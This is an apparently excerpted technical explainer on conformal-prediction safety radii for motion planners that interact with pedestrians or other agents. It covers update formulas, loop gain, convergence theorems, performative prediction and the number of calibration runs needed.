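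Committing to a side can make the plan worse. In the crossing example, always passing behind gives an objective value 7% higher than necessary at a radius of 0.4 metres, and in a narrow space the chosen side may have no route. De Groot and colleagues reduce this problem by computing a separate plan for each way of passing and comparing the objective values. They add constraints that keep each plan on its own side because they found that a suitable initial guess was not enough. Engineers who revise plans between episodes could make the same comparison, but they would have to treat a switch of sides as a new first plan with its own generous radius.

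A softer remedy is to penalise change. *SHINE* (2024), a navigation method for robots in crowds, replans continually. Rapid switching between routes makes such a robot look indecisive, so the method multiplies the estimated cost of a route by a number below 1 if the route passes people on the same sides as the previous one. An open-loop planner can instead add a penalty for every command that departs from the old plan. Suppose the car in the crossing example passes behind at a radius of 0.7 metres, and the engineers reduce the radius to 0.4. The car still passes behind if departures from the old plan count a tenth as much as departures from 1 metre per second, but it cuts in front if they count a hundredth as much.

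A penalty therefore makes a jump less likely but does not rule it out. It also makes the new plan depend on the old plan as well as on the radius, so the plan may keep drifting while the radius stays the same. Because this contradicts the definition of L_U, engineers who use such a penalty have to check the actual change in the plan.

Frey and colleagues smooth the problem by replacing hard constraints with a logarithmic penalty that rises steeply as the plan approaches them. This rounds off the kinks, and Jin and colleagues proved that with a small enough penalty weight the smoothed plan still satisfies every inequality constraint. But the routes in front and behind remain separate, so the planner can still jump between them.

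When a problem has many equally good solutions, Zuliani and colleagues penalise movement away from the current one in directions that the cost does not determine. This gives them a usable derivative without having to solve the modified problem. However, using that derivative can invalidate a safety bound if the planner still solves the original problem, because the planner may return a solution far from the one the derivative describes.

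### Predicting a policy after another agent changes

The same kind of differentiation can predict how a policy should respond when another agent behaves differently. Shi, Shishika and Wang (2026), in *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*, published such a method in October 2026. Their learner has a feedback policy with adjustable parameters θ, and a number c describes the other agent's behaviour. There are no safety constraints, so the formula for the sensitivity S = dθ/dc is shorter:

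S = −H⁻¹M

H now contains the second derivatives of the expected total reward with respect to θ, and M describes how the first derivatives change with c. If c changes by Δc, the predicted new parameters are θ + S·Δc.

Computing H and M exactly means tracing the effect of each small change through every later move by both agents. Shi and colleagues trace it for only m steps, the *depth*:

1. They sample starting states from the situation in which the learner was trained.
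2. From each one, they use a model of the game to calculate how small changes in θ and c affect the next m steps.
3. They replace everything after that with an estimate of the future reward, and treat this estimate as if it did not depend on θ or c.

If the estimate of future reward is correct and sampling adds no error, the only error comes from stopping at depth m. With η_H and η_M as bounds on the resulting errors in H and M, the error in S is at most

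(η_M + η_H·‖S‖)/(μ − η_H)

where μ is the smallest curvature of the reward at the old optimum. The bound requires η_H to be smaller than μ, so it fails if the reward is nearly flat in some direction. Both η_H and η_M shrink as the depth increases and reach zero when m covers the whole game. The decline can be slow: for a game of 15 steps in which each step's delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, η_M only halves between depth 1 and depth 7.

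The researchers tested the method on a pursuit-evasion game. The learner controls two attackers, one of whom holds a key and tries to reach the far side of a grid. The defender does not know which one has the key, but forms a belief from how they move. The number c sets how much the defender relies on that belief. On a 6 × 6 grid, where the exact answer was available for comparison, the errors fell with depth and then levelled off at around 0.1%.

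In six tests on a 20 × 20 grid, c changed by 0.2 to 0.6 and the depth was one step. Before retraining, the predicted policies earned on average 0.21 to 0.66 more reward against the changed defender than the old policies. With further training, this lead held in several tests and gradually narrowed in others.

These results concern average reward, and the error bound covers only the derivative at the old value of c. That bound does not limit how far the best policy moves when c changes by 0.6, so S cannot replace L_U in a safety argument. The method also needs a model of how the game's next state depends on c, which the planner lacks for a pedestrian.

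## Updating the plan without losing the safety guarantee

After an episode, engineers have a radius q, measured from the trial runs, that is valid for the plan they just ran. The planner made that plan with its own radius, r_old. If q is much smaller than r_old, the plan was more cautious than necessary, and a smaller radius would allow a more efficient route. But the engineers can't just switch to q, because q was measured from the pedestrian's reactions to the old plan. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add an allowance to q for how far the revised plan could shift her path, and then look for the smallest radius that includes this allowance.

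### Adding the largest possible increase

The allowance comes from research on image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for anyone to notice. Conformal prediction guards against ordinary mistakes by giving a set of labels that includes the right one with a stated probability, such as 90%. But *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) reports that on attacked photographs, the sets included the right label only about 30% of the time. The paper's method, of the same name, raises the calibrated threshold by M, the most that an attack of a given size can add to any score.

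For a planner, the revision takes the place of the attack. Let s be the score of a run under the old plan, and s′ the score that the same run, with the same noise, would have under the new plan. Suppose that s′ ≤ s + M in every run. The proof then has three steps:

1. Calibration ensures that P(s ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.
2. Whenever s ≤ q, we also have s′ ≤ s + M ≤ q + M.
3. So s′ ≤ q + M happens at least as often as s ≤ q, and P(s′ ≤ q + M) ≥ 1 − α.

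The proof does not depend on why the score rises, so it covers the worst reaction the bound permits. If the engineers choose q using the stricter rule that adds a confidence level 1 − δ, step 1, and therefore step 3, holds with that confidence.

The trajectory sensitivity provides the number M:

M = β_T · ‖π_new − π_old‖

π_old and π_new are the two action lists, and the double bars stand for the largest change in any single action. In the earlier example with 19 trial runs, q was 0.52 metres, so if M is 0.1 metres, a radius of 0.62 metres covers the new plan.

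Gendler and colleagues also show how to calculate how far coverage could fall without the correction. If the engineers kept the radius of 0.52 metres, a new run would be guaranteed to stay inside it only if its old score was at most 0.42. Of the 19 scores, 15 are that low, so coverage could fall to about 15/20, or 75%. This figure is only an estimate, because it depends on the particular scores measured.

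With images, researchers can reduce M by redesigning the score. Gendler and colleagues average the score over many copies of the image with random noise added, and doubling the noise level halves M. Engineers can't smooth a pedestrian's reactions in this way, so for a given β_T they can reduce M only by changing the plan less.

Also unlike in the image problem, the planner's M is not known before calibration, because it depends on the new plan, which depends on q and therefore on the trial runs. In their later work on feedback controllers, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues proved a version of the result that allows for this dependence. Once the trial runs are over, q and M are fixed numbers, and the three steps apply to any fresh run, provided β_T is valid for all candidate plans.

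### A radius that depends on itself

Let π*(r) be the best plan for a radius r. The new radius has to satisfy

r ≥ q + β_T · ‖π*(r) − π_old‖

The left-hand side is the radius the planner allows for, and the right-hand side is the radius the resulting plan requires. Both depend on r. A smaller r usually leads to a plan that differs more from the old one and so requires a larger radius.

If q is no larger than r_old, at least one solution exists, because the engineers can keep the old radius and plan, which reduces the condition to r_old ≥ q. They then need to find how much smaller than r_old the radius can be.

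### Searching for the smallest radius

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues offer two ways of solving the condition. The *implicit* method treats the planner as a black box:

1. Start with r = q and compute the best plan.
2. Find the largest change in any action compared with the old plan, multiply it by β_T and add q.
3. If the result is greater than r, increase r and try again.
4. Once a radius passes, narrow down the gap between it and the last one that failed by repeatedly testing the midpoint.

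Each trial value of r requires solving the planning problem again, which takes computing time but no further runs with people.

This search works even when the planner jumps between routes. In the earlier example, a car can pass in front of a crossing pedestrian or behind her. It has been passing behind with a radius of 0.9 metres, the trial runs give q = 0.5, and β_T is 1.6. For radii below about 0.68 metres, the cheapest plan cuts in front of her. That would change some commands by at least 1.6 metres per second and require a radius of more than 3 metres, so the search rejects all these plans. At about 0.68 metres, the car still passes behind her, no command changes by more than about 0.07 metres per second, and the required radius is only 0.62 metres, so the search stops there.

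Two precautions are necessary near such a jump. Testing midpoints finds the smallest valid radius only if the valid radii form one unbroken interval, so the engineers should also try values across the whole range. The car should drive exactly the plan that passed the test, because the two routes have almost the same objective value at 0.68 metres and solving the problem again might return the other route.

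### The closed formula

The *explicit* method avoids repeated planning by using the planner sensitivity L_U. The plan changes by at most L_U·|r − r_old|, so it is enough to require

r ≥ q + κ·|r − r_old|, where κ = β_T·L_U

The *loop gain* κ is the largest change in the pedestrian's path per unit change in the radius. With κ = 0.6, changing the radius by 1 metre could shift her path by up to 60 centimetres.

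If q ≤ r_old, the radius can shrink. Then |r − r_old| equals r_old − r, and the condition becomes

r ≥ q + κ·r_old − κ·r

(1 + κ)·r ≥ q + κ·r_old

so the smallest valid radius is

**r_new = (q + κ·r_old)/(1 + κ)**

The new radius is a weighted average of the measured radius and the old one. A larger κ keeps it closer to the old radius.

In one simulation, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues flew a quadcopter among five others, starting with a radius of 8 metres. The first trial runs gave q = 1.31 metres, and they set κ to 0.6, so the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. This is consistent because reducing the radius by 4.18 metres could raise a score by at most 0.6 × 4.18 = 2.51 metres, and 1.31 + 2.51 = 3.82.

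If q is greater than r_old, the radius has to grow. Now |r − r_old| equals r − r_old, which gives

(1 − κ)·r ≥ q − κ·r_old

If κ is below 1, we can divide by 1 − κ:

**r_new = (q − κ·r_old)/(1 − κ)**

With r_old = 1.0, q = 1.2 and κ = 0.6, the new radius is (1.2 − 0.6)/0.4 = 1.5 metres. The update adds 0.5 metres, although the measurement was only 0.2 metres above the old radius. Raising the radius by 0.2 metres changes the plan, which could shift the pedestrian by another 0.12 metres. Raising it by a further 0.12 metres to allow for that shift changes the plan again, which could shift the pedestrian by another 0.072 metres, and so on. These increases add up to 0.5 metres.

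If κ is 1 or more, each extra centimetre of radius could require at least another centimetre, so no radius satisfies the inequality. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues state both formulas for κ below 1, but only the growing case needs this condition, because the divisor in the shrinking case is 1 + κ, which is always positive.

| Loop gain κ | New radius from 2.0 m when q = 0.5 m | New radius from 1.0 m when q = 1.2 m |
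|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 m | 1.22 m |
| 0.6 | 1.06 m | 1.50 m |
| 0.9 | 1.21 m | 3.00 m |
| 1 | 1.25 m | none |
| 5 | 1.75 m | none |
| 38 | 1.96 m | none |

Software that uses the growing formula has to check κ first. With κ = 1.5, r_old = 1.0 and q = 1.2, the formula gives a new radius of 0.6 metres, which is smaller than the old radius even though the trial runs had just shown that the old one was too small.

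The last row of the table combines an L_U of 0.2 with the worst-case β_T of 190, calculated earlier for a car that may come within 0.8 metres of the pedestrian. The measured radius is 1.5 metres below the old one, but the new radius is only 4 centimetres smaller. Better measurements would hardly help, because the new radius would still be 1.95 metres even if the pedestrian followed the forecast perfectly and q were zero. Gendler and colleagues found something similar with an ordinary image classifier that had not been trained on noisy pictures. Its label sets kept their coverage but contained nine of the ten possible labels on average.

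### Comparing the two methods

With the same β_T and a valid L_U, the search never requires a larger radius than the formula does for the same update. The plan changes by at most L_U·|r − r_old|, so every radius that satisfies the formula's inequality also satisfies the original one.

The difference comes from radii at which the plan changes less than L_U allows. For example, the earlier car has to end up r metres short of a line 6 metres ahead, where a pedestrian is waiting behind the line. At the old radius of 2 metres, the car drove at 0.8 metres per second. If q is 0.3 metres, β_T is 2 and L_U is 0.2, then κ is 0.4 and the formula gives a radius of (0.3 + 0.4 × 2)/1.4 = 0.79 metres. But at any radius of 1 metre or less, the car drives at its preferred 1 metre per second. The largest change is therefore 0.2 metres per second, and the search finds that a radius of 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7 metres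 is enough.

The search can also find an answer when the radius has to grow and κ is above 1. If the larger radius doesn't affect the car's route, the plan stays the same and q itself is a valid new radius.

The formula is still useful because it takes a single calculation, whereas a search may be slow if each plan is expensive to compute. Engineers can also protect themselves against a wrong L_U without doing a full search. They calculate r_new with the formula, compute the new plan once, and check whether

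r_new ≥ q + β_T · (largest actual change in any action)

If the check fails, they switch to the search before anyone drives the plan, so an error in L_U only adds computing time. β_T cannot be checked this way, because it describes how people will react to a plan they have not yet encountered.

### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose the engineers run the plan of episode j independently n_j times and calculate q_j with the ᾱ formula at confidence 1 − δ_j. If the new radius r_(j+1) satisfies the condition

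r_(j+1) ≥ q_j + β_T · ‖π*(r_(j+1)) − π_j‖

then the safety theorem of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues states that

P_cal{ P(s_(j+1) ≤ r_(j+1)) ≥ 1 − α } ≥ 1 − δ_j

where s_(j+1) is the score of a new run in episode j+1. If the planner can also find a plan for that radius, then

P_cal{ P(H ≤ 0 in episode j+1) ≥ 1 − α } ≥ 1 − δ_j

The two probabilities mean the same as in calibration, except that the inner one now refers to runs of the new plan. The second statement follows from the first because the plan is safe for every path in the tube.

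With α = 0.1 and δ_j = 0.05, the probability of a safe run, averaged over all possible sets of trial runs, is at least 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%.

The 95% confidence applies to each update separately. Over 20 updates, the failure probabilities of 0.05 could add up to 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that all 20 plans meet the 90% target. To be 95% confident about all of them together, the engineers can set each δ_j to 0.0025. With 1,000 runs per episode, this raises the rank of the calibration score from 939 to 955, which makes q somewhat larger in every episode.

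The theorem requires that the runs be independent, that the pedestrians react according to the same rule in both episodes, and that β_T be a true upper bound. To protect people during the first run as well, the first plan must also be safe. The theorem does not require an accurate forecast or a loop gain below 1, and with the search it does not require L_U either.

### Finding a safe first plan

The first plan has no earlier trial runs, so Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that the engineers know a radius r_0 that makes it safe, and suggest choosing one large enough for any plan the car is allowed to drive.

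In the car simulation, the equations show that a radius of 2 metres is enough for the first plan. With this radius, the car stays at least 2.8 metres from the pedestrian's predicted position. Her random wobble stays below half a metre in all but about one run in 10,000. As long as it does, the car's push can move her by at most about 1.3 metres in five seconds, even if it always acts in the worst direction, so she stays within 1.8 metres of her predicted position. Engineers working with real people don't have such equations, so they have to rely on a generous guess, supported by simulations or slow trials on a test track.

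They can check the guess with a small batch of runs before exposing more people. At the usual safety level, the check takes at least 29 runs, and 29 are enough if every score is below r_0.

The later guarantees can hold even if the first plan turns out to be unsafe. In their work on feedback controllers, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues state that the first policy need not be safe, because the theorem requires only that the runs show how the system behaves under that policy. The later guarantees don't protect people who take part in the first episode, however, so the assumption that the first plan is safe remains necessary when real people are involved.

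### When the sensitivity bound is too low

If β_T is too low, the new radius may be too small, and nothing in the old runs will reveal this. Engineers who doubt their value can take a smaller step than the formula allows. Any radius between r_new and r_old is also valid, and it leaves room for a larger loop gain. The highest value of κ for which a chosen radius r is still safe is

(r − q)/(r_old − r)

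In the quadcopter example, a new radius of 3.82 metres is safe only if κ is at most 0.6. A radius of 5 metres would be safe up to κ = (5 − 1.31)/(8 − 5) = 1.23, about twice the first limit. The larger radius is a useful precaution because Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues state the value of 0.6 without showing how they obtained it.

The engineers can test the radius on data from the next episode, but by then people have already encountered the new plan. If only 850 of 1,000 runs stay within a radius that should cover at least 90%, chance is not a plausible explanation. The engineers should then stop using the new plan, return to a tested one and increase β_T. Running the new plan in small batches limits how many people encounter it before the engineers can detect such a problem.

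If β_T is valid only while the car keeps its required distance, it may not hold when the radius grows. Suppose again that r_old is 1.0 metre and q is 1.2 metres. The old plan allowed for a deviation of only 1.0 metre, so in some of the runs that q covers, the car may have come within 0.6 metres of the pedestrian instead of keeping the required 0.8. The engineers then have to calculate β_T for distances down to 0.6 metres, and the result will be larger because this pedestrian reacts more sharply at close range.

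If no finite β_T exists because people's reactions jump, neither the search nor the formula works, and the engineers need a different kind of method.

### When no plan fits the new radius

A smaller radius never makes the planning problem impossible, because the smaller tube lies inside the old one and the old plan is still permitted. The best plan is therefore at least as good as before. The update can fail only when the radius grows, either because no radius satisfies the condition or because the planner finds no route that keeps far enough away.

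In Cherenson and Panagou's method for robot teams, the robots return to their original conservative margins if no set of margins satisfies the conditions. The guarantee still holds without a correction for data-dependent choice because the engineers chose those margins before seeing the latest trial runs. However, the rule assumes that the original margins remain valid in every episode, not only the first, even if the surroundings change.

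This fallback is important in the formation task, where ground vehicles and drones steer around obstacles together. The sensitivity coefficients, which play the role of κ, are 9.4 and 10.3. Since both are above 1, a margin can never grow step by step. If the measured value for either vehicle type exceeds its current margin, no solution exists and both types return to their starting margins.

Several margins are also harder to shrink than one, because changing any of them affects the errors of all the robots. In this task, a margin is an allowance for errors in predicted acceleration. Suppose the drones' measured value is only 0.1 metres per second squared below their margin. Even if that margin stays the same, the ground vehicles' margin can fall by at most 0.1/10.3, or about 0.01. The type of robot with the least room to spare can therefore limit how far the whole team's margins can shrink.

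Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead suggest limiting the radius to a fixed range from r_min to r_max. Raising a shrinking radius to r_min is harmless, provided r_min is not above the old radius. But if the formula gives 3 metres and r_max is 2 metres, cutting the radius to 2 removes part of the allowance the proof depends on. The cut is safe only if the engineers have another reason to trust r_max, for instance because it is large enough for every permitted plan.

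Sometimes the engineers can keep the old plan even if the measured radius exceeds r_old. A larger radius means that more people than expected may have left the tube, but not necessarily that they were in danger, so the engineers can count the unsafe runs directly. If at most 84 of 1,000 runs were unsafe, the engineers can be 95% confident that the plan is safe at least 90% of the time. To be able to use either this count or the calibrated radius, they should divide δ between the two tests before looking at the data. If the count is also too high and no safe fallback exists, the car should not drive among people until the engineers have found another plan.

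## Repeating the update and knowing when to stop

After an update, the engineers can run the new plan, measure again and repeat. The safety theorem covers each update but does not guarantee that the radius will converge. If the radius keeps changing, the engineers never reach a final plan and people keep encountering new ones.

### A radius that reproduces itself

Let Q(r) be the exact radius that covers 90% of runs when the car drives the best plan for radius r. The measured radius q estimates Q(r) from a limited number of runs. A *fixed point* is a radius r* for which Q(r*) = r*. If the planner allows for r*, the pedestrian's behavior requires exactly r*, so the update does not change the radius.

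Suppose calibration is exact and Q(r) = 0.9 − 0.2r, in metres. A smaller radius brings the car closer, which pushes the pedestrian further off her forecast path. The fixed point is 0.75, because 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.75. The table compares plain recalibration, which adopts each measured radius unchanged, with the corrected formula at a loop gain κ of 0.3.

| Episode | Plain: radius in use | Plain: radius required | Corrected: radius in use | Corrected: radius required |
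|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0.500 | 2.000 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.846 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.749 |
| 3 | 0.740 | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.750 |

Both approach 0.75 because Q is a *contraction*. Two radii 1 metre apart lead to requirements only 0.2 metres apart, so each plain recalibration cuts the distance to the fixed point to a fifth. If the slope were −1.2 instead of −0.2, each recalibration would increase that distance by 20%, and the radius would swing more and more widely around the fixed point.

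Plain recalibration reaches the right answer here, but in episode 1 the car drives with a radius of 0.5 metres when it needs 0.8. The corrected radius is large enough in every episode.

### How quickly the radius settles

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues proved a convergence theorem for the corrected formula. Let e_j be the distance between the radius in episode j and the fixed point, and let η_j = q_j − Q(r_j) be the calibration error. The argument goes as follows:

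1. Changing the radius from r to r′ changes the score of every run by at most κ·|r − r′|. The radius that covers 90% of runs then changes by no more than that, so |Q(r_j) − r*| ≤ κ·e_j.
2. Subtracting r* from both sides of the shrinking formula gives (1 + κ)(r_(j+1) − r*) = [Q(r_j) − r*] + κ(r_j − r*) + η_j.
3. The first two terms on the right are each at most κ·e_j in size, so

   e_(j+1) ≤ (2κ/(1 + κ))·e_j + |η_j|/(1 + κ)

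4. The same steps for a growing radius give

   e_(j+1) ≤ (2κ/(1 − κ))·e_j + |η_j|/(1 − κ)

The theorem applies the weaker of the two bounds, the one for growing steps, to every episode. The factor 2κ/(1 − κ) is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3. In that case, if the calibration error never exceeds C, the radius ends up within C/(1 − 3κ) of the fixed point.

| Loop gain κ | Factor when shrinking | Factor when growing | Final distance allowed by the theorem |
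|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 1.4 × C |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.5 × C |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 10 × C |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 3.00 | no bound |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 18.00 | no bound |

The factor for shrinking steps is below 1 for every κ below 1. Engineers who start with a generous radius mostly take shrinking steps, and they take only shrinking steps if there is no calibration error. In that case, if r_j is above r*, the required radius Q(r_j) is at most r* + κ(r_j − r*), which is below r_j, so the radius shrinks. It also cannot fall below r*, because the first term in step 2 is at least −κ(r_j − r*) and the second term cancels it. The radius therefore decreases to r* for any κ below 1. The proof relies on the 1/3 limit on κ, but a method with a higher κ may still converge. The quadcopter simulation has κ = 0.6, which is between 1/3 and 1.

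Calibration error complicates matters near the fixed point, where it can push the radius too low and force a growing step. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues bound this error by

|η_j| ≤ (α − ᾱ)/f + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))/f

with confidence 1 − δ, where f is the lowest density of scores near the 90% level. The first term arises because the ᾱ formula deliberately aims above 90% coverage, and the second is sampling error. Suppose that each extra centimetre of radius covers at least another 1% of runs. With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the two terms are 3.9 and 4.3 centimetres, or 8.2 in total. At κ = 0.2, the theorem then puts the final radius within about 20 centimetres of the fixed point. At κ = 0.3, it allows 82 centimetres, which is more than the whole radius in the example above. Halving the calibration error takes four times as many runs.

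A related result guarantees that the next plan has a cost no higher than the current one if the radius is above r* and the calibration error is smaller than (1 − κ)(r_j − r*). With the same figures and κ = 0.2, this guarantee holds until the radius is about 10 centimetres above the fixed point. Closer than that, a new episode may raise or lower the cost.

### Safety in every episode or only at the end

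Binny and Dixit published a different convergence theorem in November 2025. Their robot uses model predictive control, a feedback method that makes a short plan, carries out the first action and then plans again. Their theorem follows the whole probability distribution of the paths that the robot and the people around it take, where Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues follow a single radius. One episode consists of two operations:

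- Calibration turns the distribution of paths into a safety margin. If two distributions are a distance d apart, their margins differ by at most L_CP·d.
- Running the controller with that margin produces a new distribution of paths. If two margins differ by m, the resulting distributions are at most L_MPC·m apart.

The distance here is the *earth mover's distance*, the average distance probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. If L_MPC·L_CP is below 1, the two operations together form a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeating them then leads to a single distribution that no longer changes, wherever the process starts.

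The condition on L_CP is harder to meet than it looks, because the earth mover's distance is an average and a margin depends on rare runs. Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but suppose that 91% of pedestrians stray 0.5 metres from the forecast and 9% stray 2.5 metres. A radius of 0.5 metres is then enough to cover 90% of them. If another 2% begin to stray 2.5 metres, the distribution moves by only 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 metres, but the required radius rises by 2 metres, 50 times as much. A trajectory sensitivity β_T excludes this case because it limits the change in every run. The theorem also treats calibration as exact, so it has no counterpart to the error term η.

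To keep the margin from changing abruptly, Binny and Dixit smooth it:

new margin = (1 − γ) × old margin + γ × measured margin

They chose the weight γ by hand and mostly used 0.8 or 0.9. The shrinking formula of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues has the same form, with γ = 1/(1 + κ), so a weight of 0.8 is as cautious as a loop gain of 0.25 when the margin is shrinking. When the margin has to grow, smoothing makes it too small to be safe. For example, if the old radius is 1.0 metre and the measured one is 1.2 metres, a weight of 0.8 gives 1.16 metres, which is too small even for the old plan. The growing formula with κ = 0.25 gives 1.27 metres.

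This matters because Binny and Dixit start with no margin, so their margin has to grow first, and they promise the required safety level only at the fixed point. In their simulation with two agents, 42.5% of the initial runs, which had no margin, ended in a collision. Cherenson and Panagou also distinguish convergence to a fixed point from coverage after each update.

If all the trial runs take place in a simulator, engineers can accept the weaker guarantee, since a simulated collision hurts nobody and only the final plan will be used around real people. Starting from zero also avoids having to find a safe first plan. If the trial runs involve real people, or the machines being revised are already in use, engineers need the guarantee that covers every episode and must supply a value for β_T. That guarantee also doesn't depend on convergence, so they can stop after any episode.

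The simulator user doesn't strictly need convergence either. An episode's scores are always valid for the plan that produced them. If the measured radius is no larger than the one the planner allowed for, that plan meets the safety requirement in the simulator, even if another round would change the plan.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

The idea of a fixed point between a prediction and its effects comes from research on machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Forecasts of traffic and crime can also change what they forecast. In practice, organisations respond by repeatedly retraining their models on new data.

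Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. They proved that retraining converges to such a model if the measure of error is smooth and curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, and if the data change slowly enough as the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. They also assume that using the same model twice produces the same distribution of data, just as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that the pedestrian's way of reacting stays the same.

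Binny and Dixit adapted this framework directly. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, in their later paper on feedback controllers, describe their problem as conceptually related but say it needs safety guarantees that ordinary prediction doesn't.

A stable model is not necessarily the best one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable model forecasts heads with a probability of 75%, and heads comes up exactly that often. A model that forecasts 83% has a lower average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188) because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the gap between stable and best models can be arbitrarily large, and gives an example in which retraining settles on the worst possible model.

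The same applies to a planner. At the fixed point, the radius fits the plan, but another safe plan with a better objective value may exist. For example, if the car slowed down early, the pedestrian might walk more predictably and need a much smaller tube. The planner would never find that plan, because it treats the tube as fixed and optimizes the route around it.

### When feedback is too strong

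Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, measure feedback by a sensitivity L, where changing the predictor by a distance d changes the probability of any event by at most L·d. They prove that if L is 1 or more, no method with a finite number of samples can guarantee both the required coverage at the fixed point and a useful prediction in all such environments. A prediction is useless if it includes every possible outcome, as a tube of infinite radius does.

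The proof uses two coins that react to a forecast θ, the stated probability of heads:

1. The first coin lands heads slightly more often than forecast, with probability θ + ε but never more than 1 − ε. The second lands heads slightly less often, with probability θ − ε but never less than ε.
2. Retraining sets the next forecast to the observed frequency. With the first coin, the forecast creeps up until heads is almost certain. With the second, it creeps down until tails is almost certain.
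3. At any given forecast, the two coins differ by at most 2ε. If ε is small compared with 1/n, then n tosses cannot reliably tell them apart, whatever forecasts the method tries.
4. At the fixed point, the only useful prediction with 90% coverage is "heads" for the first coin and "tails" for the second. A method that cannot distinguish the coins must sometimes choose wrongly or else answer "heads or tails".

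With 1,000 tosses and ε = 0.0001, a method that always gives a single answer is wrong at least 27% of the time for one of the coins, so its coverage for that coin is at most 73%. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem, because for any number of tosses, some pair of coins has a smaller ε.

If L is below 1, useful guarantees are possible but need roughly 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is 4 times as much for L = 0.5 and 100 times for L = 0.9. More data is needed because feedback multiplies a small error in measuring the environment by 1/(1 − L) by the time the system settles. The method doesn't have to reach the fixed point exactly, since a predictor within a distance d of it loses at most L·d in coverage. For L = 0.5 and d = 0.04, the loss is at most two percentage points.

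Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend estimating L before deployment and, if it is 1 or more, weakening the predictor's influence on decisions. In the planning problem, engineers can similarly make the planner less sensitive to the radius.

The impossibility result does not rule out the per-episode guarantee, which concerns only the next plan and not where the process ends. When the forecast for the second coin is 0.95, "heads" is right almost 95% of the time, and lowering the forecast by 0.01 reduces this by at most one percentage point. A method can guarantee that much without identifying the coin. But it cannot determine that continued retraining will lower the forecast by 0.0001 per round, so that after about 500 rounds "heads" no longer reaches 90%. It would then have to stop retraining or give the useless answer. Similarly, the shrinking formula remains safe when κ is above 1, and the engineers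 can always keep a plan whose measured radius is small enough.

The two thresholds of 1 also apply to different quantities. κ is the extra deviation in metres per metre of radius, while L measures changes in probability. If a pedestrian's path varies by only a millimetre from run to run, moving all her paths by 1 centimetre makes some events go from certain to impossible, the largest possible change in probability, but the radius only has to grow by 1 centimetre. A planner with κ below 1 may therefore have a very large L.

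### Confidence over many episodes

As the previous section showed, adding up the failure probabilities (the *union bound*) gives no joint guarantee for 20 updates at δ = 0.05. Because each episode uses fresh runs, its chance of failure is at most 5% whatever happened before, so the engineers can multiply the success probabilities instead. The chance that all 20 updates succeed is then at least 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, but this guarantee is still far too weak. A failure here is a plan whose coverage falls below 90%, perhaps only slightly, and the expected number of failures in 20 updates is at most one.

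Multiplying hardly relaxes the δ of 0.0025 needed for joint confidence of 95%, since it would allow only 0.00256. A smaller δ also requires more runs, because the ᾱ formula gives a radius only if

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2α²)

which is 300 runs per episode for δ = 0.0025 and α = 0.1. The exact binomial rule used by Cherenson and Panagou requires only that (1 − α)ⁿ is at most δ, so 57 runs are enough.

| Updates to cover jointly | δ for each | Minimum runs per episode, ᾱ formula | Minimum runs per episode, exact rule |
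|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 150 | 29 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 300 | 57 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 381 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 496 | 94 |

The minimum number of runs needed for joint confidence grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates. With that minimum, however, the radius is the largest score of the episode, so engineers will usually want more runs.

Whoever runs the updates has to choose the values of δ before the first episode. If they don't know how many updates they will make, they can use a decreasing series such as δ_j = 0.05/(j(j + 1)) for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, whose sum never exceeds 0.05. With this series, the ᾱ formula needs 452 runs for the 20th update.

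Confidence in the convergence theorem falls in the same way. Its statement about the radius after many episodes holds with probability 1 minus the sum of all the δ values, so a constant δ of 0.05 eventually leaves no guarantee. The radius reaches the fixed point exactly only if the number of runs per episode also grows without limit.

### When to stop

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues stop when both the radius and the plan change by less than a chosen threshold. A small change in the radius alone can be misleading, because a cautious update takes small steps even when the radius is far from the measured value. When the radius shrinks, the step is (r_j − q_j)/(1 + κ). In the earlier example with κ = 38, the radius shrank by only 4 centimetres although it was 1.5 metres larger than the measured value.

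The gap between the radius in use and the measured radius is a better guide. If κ is below 1, the distance to the fixed point is at most

(|r_j − q_j| + |η_j|)/(1 − κ)

With κ = 0.2, a gap of 5 centimetres and a calibration error of up to 8.2 centimetres, the fixed point is at most 16.5 centimetres away. The measured radius will keep fluctuating by as much as the calibration error, so a stopping threshold far below that error makes little sense.

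Binny and Dixit give two stopping rules. The rule in their text compares successive smoothed margins, while the one in their pseudocode compares the newly measured margin with the margin in use. With a smoothing weight of 0.2, the second difference is five times the first, so the rule in the text could stop the updates much too early.

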